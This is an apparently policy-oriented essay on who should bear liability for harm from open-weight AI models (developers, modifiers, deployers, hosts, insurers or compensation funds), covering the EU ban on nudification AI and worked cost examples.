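Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and those that produce child sexual abuse material. Before that, it had mostly treated such images as a problem of illegal content and privacy (Euronews, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

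A website built to "undress" people in images is clearly illegal under the ban. A general image service is also illegal if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union's examples of such safeguards include filters, training a model to refuse, abuse detection and complaint procedures. A non-profit host of an image model would have to meet the same standard as a company. The ban is unlikely to affect the Utility's Apertus service, because Apertus accepts images but produces only text.

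The original developer of an open image model has more room to avoid liability. A system falls under this part of the ban only if it can make the forbidden images without "significant technical modification". The developer could therefore be liable if the model produces them on request as soon as someone installs it, but has a good defence if someone has to retrain it first. Adding a ready-made LoRA is the difficult case, because it changes the model a lot but the user only has to load a file. The regulation also lets authorities consider an open-source release when deciding what corrections are reasonable. This is sensible because a developer can't correct copies on other people's machines.

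The person who made the LoRA is the more obvious culprit, but the ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act normally treats weights on their own as a component of one. It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers distributing weights alone. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, the Swedish digital-rights commentator Alexandersson (2026) doubts whether it does, but goes on to treat uploading a LoRA made for undressing people as illegal. A modifier who supplies the weights with a program that runs them is much more clearly within the ban. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, and it would be useful for them to settle whether weights alone are covered.

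The ban doesn't seem to cover a private person who makes such an image at home, such as a teenager who uses a downloaded model to undress a classmate in a photo. Alexandersson reads the ban as covering this too, but it forbids use by a "deployer", and the AI Act's definition of that term excludes people acting for purely personal, non-professional reasons. In that case, the victim has to rely on national criminal law. Under an EU directive, every member state must by June 2027 make it a crime to share such images where this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive doesn't require them to punish someone who makes such an image of an adult but doesn't share it. Stricter criminal law applies to child sexual abuse material.

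Many of the people the ban covers will be hard to find. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that 46 women and four men were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, and that eight of the women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For 22 members, they found pages with the member's biography or portrait alongside links to tools for making such images. Most of the harm was on small sites, often outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models, and to place duties on app stores, payment companies and web hosts.

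Hugging Face is much easier to find than an anonymous modifier. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Commission said it was examining a research report alleging that the site gave people access to tools for making non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material. This was not a lawsuit or a finding of guilt. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a site that stores other people's files is generally not liable for illegal ones until it knows about them. It must then act quickly to keep that protection. A victim who can't identify the modifier can therefore report the file to Hugging Face.

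## Who should be responsible when copies cannot be recalled

A person harmed by an altered model may have nobody worth suing, and legal scholars disagree about who should pay. Some would hold the developer responsible because it chose to publish the weights. Others would hold the modifier or deployer responsible because they chose how to use the weights, or the host because it could have stopped that use. If none of them can pay, the public could share the loss through insurance or a compensation fund.

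Most of this scholarship is about large companies that run their own models. An article on the legal site Lawfare, for example, discusses how tort law (the law on compensating people for wrongful harm) applies to frontier developers, but leaves fine-tuners and cloud providers to future work. Anyone asking about a university's model on a donated server has to adapt arguments made for other cases.

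### How to judge a rule

Lawyers and economists often start by asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, since making that party pay gives it a reason to act. Suppose 200 companies use a model whose published weights contain a fault in its advice on drugs. The developer could correct the fault for €50,000, while the companies would spend €400,000 in total if each paid €2,000 to find and work around it. The developer should therefore be responsible. But if the fault is only in an altered copy that one company picked, that company's €2,000 test is probably cheaper than anything the developer could do.

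It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Casper and colleagues point out that several parties in different countries often modify an open model in turn, which makes it harder to work out who is accountable.

To be compensated, the victim must also be able to find the responsible party, and that party must have enough money to pay. A person who removes a model's safeguards could have prevented the harm simply by leaving them in place, but may be anonymous or poor.

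A liability rule can also drive away useful projects. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) warns that community projects usually lack the savings or insurance to survive a lawsuit, so a badly designed rule could leave the field to large companies. Metagov, which runs the Utility on grants, might not survive a large claim, although ETH Zurich and EPFL probably could.

### The developer

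The case for holding the developer responsible rests on its choice to publish the weights. It could have tested the model first, and if it had kept the weights private, nobody else could have used them to harm anyone. The law professor Bryan Choi argues in *Tainted Source Code* (2025) that giving the model away is no excuse, and compares free software to donated food. Under traditional common law, people who gave away tainted food were as liable as people who sold it. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection.

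In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), Choi applies the argument to models. He thinks exempting them from liability would revive charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that let charities avoid paying for harm they caused. A gift may be generous and very useful to society, but the giver should still take reasonable care.

One of Choi's own examples shows how little such a rule might achieve against a small project. A single unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a free data-compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers. From 2021, strangers using false names won his trust and pressed him to hand over control. In February 2024 one of them added a hidden way to break into other people's computers, and another programmer noticed it just in time. A lawsuit against Collin would have compensated almost nobody, and the attackers had deceived him too.

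Scholars also disagree about exemptions. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open and closed models to the same standards, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open systems to encourage their development, while accepting that this may increase misuse. Apertus would probably qualify for Wu's exemption, but it might not qualify for Atkinson's because its makers want public offices to use it for everyday work as well as research.

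Even those who would hold developers liable disagree about whether victims should have to prove carelessness. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues for strict liability, which requires no such proof. He says that nobody yet knows how to prevent some failures of advanced AI, so a court could not point to a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan (2026) replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a court can find the release itself careless if the remaining risk was too high. This seems right, and it suits open weights well because their release cannot be undone.

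Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because it would make developers pay for other people's mistakes. He imagines a developer that gives its weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks no court would make the developer pay for a wrong diagnosis unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. The example applies less well to a developer that publishes its weights for everyone, because that developer has not chosen a trustworthy partner and knows that some people who download the model will remove its safeguards.

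Bankruptcy also limits what strict liability can achieve. Ramakrishnan supposes that a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three sets of safety measures, and without any of them the risk is 2%. The costs and risks below are his, and the rest follows from them:

| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected payout | Developer's total cost | Society's total cost |
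|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m | $205m | $400m |

The developer cannot lose more than it owns, so under strict liability its cheapest choice is the basic measures, although they are the worst of the three for society. Under a negligence rule, courts might accept the advanced measures as reasonable care. The developer would then choose them, because it would spend $50 million on them and owe nothing if the catastrophe happened. But if courts required the comprehensive measures, the developer would still save money by taking the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage both of the stronger options, which seems too optimistic for the most expensive one.

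Liability would influence a public project worth $5 million even less. Without safety measures, its expected payout would be only $100,000, so the threat of lawsuits would not justify spending $10 million on them. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough, and that government or neutral experts need the power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

### The modifier and the deployer

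Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, holds nearly the opposite view. Ramakrishnan quotes him as saying that liability should arise only from products built for particular customer needs, not from the models underneath. This view is appealing because the maker of a general model cannot foresee all its uses, whereas someone who builds a health app knows that people will ask it about drugs.

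The person who alters a model also knows what they changed. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) argues that someone who holds the weights of the model they modify may be better able to find and reduce the resulting risks than someone who fine-tunes a model through a company's online service.

Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) add in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, written for an American advocacy group, that anyone able to deploy a complex model, especially for money, should have or obtain the means to check it. They would limit deployers' responsibility, since they think developers are often best placed to correct biases built into a model and that, for some kinds of misuse, the authorities should pursue only the person who misused it.

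Nobel and colleagues suggest giving deployers a "duty to inquire" that grows with the risk. A club that uses a model to draft its newsletter might only have to read the developer's documentation. A company selling medical advice might have to look up known faults and have a pharmacist test the answers. A deployer of AI Singapore's modified Apertus could easily learn that nobody had aligned it for safety, because the warning is on a hosting company's page.

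But careful checking will not catch everything. Choi considers it impractical to make commercial vendors inspect all the free code they use. In the XZ case, thousands of companies would each have had to find the same well-hidden flaw. Nobel and colleagues add that deployers cannot properly inspect a model if its developer keeps the training data or methods secret. Full openness therefore makes a duty to inquire fairer, although a small deployer may still lack the skill to use what the developer publishes.

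Not everyone who weakens a model's safeguards is reckless. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets did so by accident. A volunteer who adapts Apertus to a local dialect could make it more dangerous without knowing. Making that volunteer pay for every resulting injury would discourage the kind of adaptation that public-interest developers hope for. Someone who removes safeguards deliberately and anonymously would still pay nothing.

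*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* also reports that verifiable cases of downstream developers causing concrete harm are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. If so, many victims would lose their cases even under a rule that favoured them.

### The host

A host can be located and can act immediately, unlike someone who modifies a model anonymously. Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could hold companies that host open models liable when misuse was foreseeable and the host could have prevented it. They also warn that such liability might discourage companies from providing essential services.

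Some proposals would also cover sites that only store files. Choi cites a 2020 report in which the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, recommended that Congress make the operators of major open-source repositories liable as if they had assembled the final product. In *Code as Content*, Cheng (2025) uses GitHub as a case study to argue that lawmakers who regulate online content pay too little attention to how such platforms work.

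A site that stores files and a service that runs models should have different duties, because they control different things. A sensible rule would hold each responsible for harm it could have stopped, and only once it knew or should have known of the danger.

The case for holding a host liable is good when the host has ignored a clear warning. It is much weaker when a host runs somebody else's model with ordinary care and the model makes a mistake nobody has reported. A host that had to pay for every such mistake would probably drop models with few users first, including those for languages with few speakers.

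### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance could let a victim recover the full loss without bankrupting the person responsible, but only if insurers are willing to sell it. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) treat the availability of insurance as one factor in how much liability is reasonable. According to a 2025 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, some AI companies may be unable to get cover. The richest could set aside their own money instead, but newer competitors might not be able to.

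Ramakrishnan explains that a general-purpose model is hard to insure because an insurer needs some idea of what could go wrong, and people can use such a model for almost anything. A deployer's risk is easier to estimate because its product has a narrower purpose. Governments could therefore start by requiring insurance from companies that sell AI advice in areas such as medicine, rather than from everyone who publishes weights. A charity with a free chat page would be harder to insure than a medical app, since people may ask it anything.

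A compensation fund would cover victims when nobody responsible has insurance. A useful precedent is the American fund that pays many people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan reports that lawsuits probably drove some beneficial vaccines off the market, and cites research that credits the industry's revival to legislation shielding manufacturers. A tax on each vaccine dose supports the fund, but no such tax could work for model weights that people copy for free.

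Road accidents are a closer match. Switzerland has a national guarantee fund for people injured by unidentified or uninsured drivers, which motorists support through their insurance. Someone harmed by a model that an anonymous person modified has nobody to sue, much like the victim of a hit-and-run driver. But it is usually obvious that a car caused a crash, whereas someone who took the wrong dose may have no record of what the model told her. A fund for people harmed by AI models would need rules of evidence that dishonest claimants could not easily exploit.

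A government could fund compensation through a charge on commercial hosting, similar to the "light dues" that shipowners pay to finance lighthouses. Tan and colleagues compare large AI models to lighthouses funded this way, though they are discussing running costs, not compensation. If hosts of open models earned €200 million a year, a 0.5% charge would raise €1 million, enough for ten claims of €100,000. Hosts could fairly complain that they were paying for injuries caused by private copies. General taxation would avoid this, and since the public benefits from free models, it seems reasonable for the public to bear some of the cost.

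### One injury under the four answers

Suppose a university publishes a model, and someone using a false name trains a copy to stop giving medical warnings. A small company builds the altered copy into a health app, which it runs through a commercial host. A customer, Marta, asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner. The original model would have warned her about bleeding, but the app tells her the combination is safe. She ends up in hospital with losses of €100,000, and the company has only €20,000 and no insurance.

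If Marta had asked the unaltered model through a non-profit host, she would have received the warning and probably avoided the injury. To compare the rules, though, suppose she used the host and the unaltered model contained the same error. The host has €50,000 and no insurance.

| Who should be responsible | Altered copy in the company's app | Unaltered model through the non-profit host |
|---|---|---|
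| Developer, careless or not | University pays €100,000 | University pays €100,000 |
| Developer, only if careless | University probably pays nothing | University pays €100,000 if reasonable testing would have found the error |
| Modifier or deployer | Company pays €20,000, and nobody can find the modifier | Non-profit pays €50,000, because it is also the deployer |
| Host, careless or not | Commercial host pays €100,000 | Non-profit pays €50,000 |
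| Host, only after a warning | Commercial host pays only if it ignored a complaint | Non-profit pays up to €50,000 if it ignored a complaint |
| The public, through a fund | Fund pays €100,000 and can recover €20,000 from the company | Fund pays €100,000 and can recover money from whoever was careless |

In the first version, the company is the fairest party to hold responsible because it sold medical advice without doing a basic test. However, it can cover only a fifth of Marta's loss. Compulsory insurance would solve most of this problem, and a fund could pay if the company had illegally failed to buy any. Making the university pay would compensate her fully, but someone else introduced the fault, and the university could have prevented it only by withholding the model from everyone.

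In the second version, the university has a much stronger duty because the error is in its own weights, every user is exposed to it, and a test of common drug combinations would be cheap. Yet two of the four answers hold the non-profit solely responsible, as it counts as both host and deployer. It could go bankrupt over a mistake it did not make, and its other users would lose the service.

Dividing responsibility works better than assigning it all to one party. Developers would pay for harm caused by faults in their own weights that reasonable testing would have found, and deployers for harm caused by what they chose to build. Hosts would pay for harm from dangers they knew about and ignored. A fund would cover victims whom none of these parties could compensate. The main disadvantage is that a victim might need expert help to find out where the error came from. The fund could pay the victim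 first and seek repayment from the other parties afterwards.

### When giving up control is safer than keeping it

Nobel and colleagues describe a perverse incentive in the current rules. A developer that publishes weights "as is" can argue that it had no control over what happened next. A developer that keeps control has more opportunities to prevent harm, so a court can more easily blame it for failing to do so. They conclude that the "most irreversible form of openness" may carry the least legal risk.

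Suppose a university can publish only a model's weights or also pay for a public host. Without the host, 10 people a year are seriously injured after using poorly configured copies. With it, those people use the hosted version and only 2 are injured, at a cost of €100,000 each. If the university is liable for injuries from the hosted version but not from downloaded copies, hosting costs it €200,000 a year in claims, while publishing only the weights costs it nothing in claims. Its lawyers would advise it not to host the model, even though hosting would prevent 8 serious injuries a year.

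Good records can have the same effect. Nobel and colleagues note that logs, system prompts and internal safety tests leave a "paper trail" that a victim's lawyer can use. Ramakrishnan adds that a company that investigates a danger and releases the model anyway may later have to explain why, and may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. The Apertus team published how often jailbreaks succeed against its models, an embarrassing figure that a less careful developer would not have if it never ran the test.

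Taking care can still help a host in court. In the American lawsuits Ramakrishnan reviewed, developers accused over a model's dangerous behaviour argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, and records make that defence more convincing. Neither article measures how often fear of liability has stopped anyone from hosting or testing a model, so the size of this effect is uncertain. It is probably greatest for small hosts, because even a lawsuit they would win could cost more than they have.

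Lawmakers could reduce the imbalance by increasing the legal risk of reckless releases, reducing it for careful hosts, or both. Nobel and colleagues favour penalising the reckless distribution of dangerous components while protecting the openness that lets outsiders audit and improve them. American courts may limit such penalties, because a federal court treated encryption code as protected speech in the 1990s and judges could extend that reasoning to model weights. Regulating a hosting service would then be easier than regulating the publication of a file, and the imbalance would remain unless lawmakers also protected careful hosts.

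### Protection for careful hosts

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Garcia and colleagues propose one for developers of open models. A developer whose model passed testing and certification before release would have met its duty of care. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer that skipped it would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm.

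Legislators could adapt this for hosts. To qualify, a host might have to name the exact version it runs, filter requests and answers, keep limited logs, respond to serious complaints within two working days, and withdraw a model it knows to be dangerous. If Marta's non-profit host had done all this before anyone reported the error, it would owe her nothing.

Hosts can agree on such a standard without a new law. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards already have legal weight in the United States, because courts judge care by what is reasonable and not just by what is common. A host that followed a respected standard would have useful evidence in its defence, though a court could still find the standard too weak.

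One objection to a safe harbour is that it protects the host at the victim's expense. Marta's injury would be just as serious if the host had followed every rule, so the protection is hard to defend without a fund or a solvent developer to compensate her. Hosts might also do only what the list required, even after better methods became available, and large companies could press for conditions that only they could afford. Revising the list regularly and simplifying the requirements for small hosts would help, but a host should lose any protection once it knows about a particular danger and fails to act.

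Certifying models is also difficult because the Apertus team plans regular new releases and other people keep publishing modified versions. If every version needed a new certificate, small developers who modify the model would probably stop publishing or publish anonymously. If modified versions kept the original certificate, deployers would learn very little from it about whether those versions are safe.

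### A duty to pass on incident reports

A law or a funding agreement could require hosts and commercial deployers to remove personal details from serious reports and pass them on to developers within a few days. Tse and colleagues note that TC260, a Chinese standards body, recommends closer cooperation between open-source developers and their communities on rules for disclosing risks. Nobel and colleagues also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, which would help when an employer prefers not to record a danger.

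Hosts will be reluctant to send reports if lawyers can use each one as an admission of fault. American aviation offers a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A similar rule for AI could stop courts from treating the act of reporting as an admission. The rule should not shield the original conversation or the host's logs, which a victim may need as evidence.

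Reports would also put the developer on notice of dangers in copies it cannot recall. The law should therefore require only what the developer can do, such as investigating promptly, warning known users and correcting the next version. Even these duties could overwhelm a small team if hosts forwarded every complaint to protect themselves. Defining serious incidents narrowly would reduce reports, but some early signs of danger would then go unreported.

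### Conditions on public money

Governments and foundations can impose conditions on their grants without new legislation. They could require a developer to test a version without refusals before publishing it, name someone to receive incident reports, and budget for corrections after release. They could require a host to have a complaint procedure and a feedback agreement like Proton's. A funder could also put 1% of a €10 million programme into a compensation fund, which would cover one injury like Marta's.

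Funders can enforce these conditions most easily before the developer publishes the weights, while they can still withhold money. After that, they can stop paying for the next version but cannot change what people do with the current one. The conditions would also have no effect on an anonymous modifier or a commercial host that takes no public money. Funders could keep adding duties to the projects that already behave best.

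Small projects would also have to pay for compliance. If answering complaints properly takes a part-time employee who costs €40,000 a year, a host with a €100,000 grant would spend 40% of it on that work. Funders should pay for the duties they impose, or require less of smaller hosts. Governments could also use grant conditions to influence what a model says. Limiting the conditions to testing, reporting and corrections, and publishing them in full, would make such interference easier to spot.
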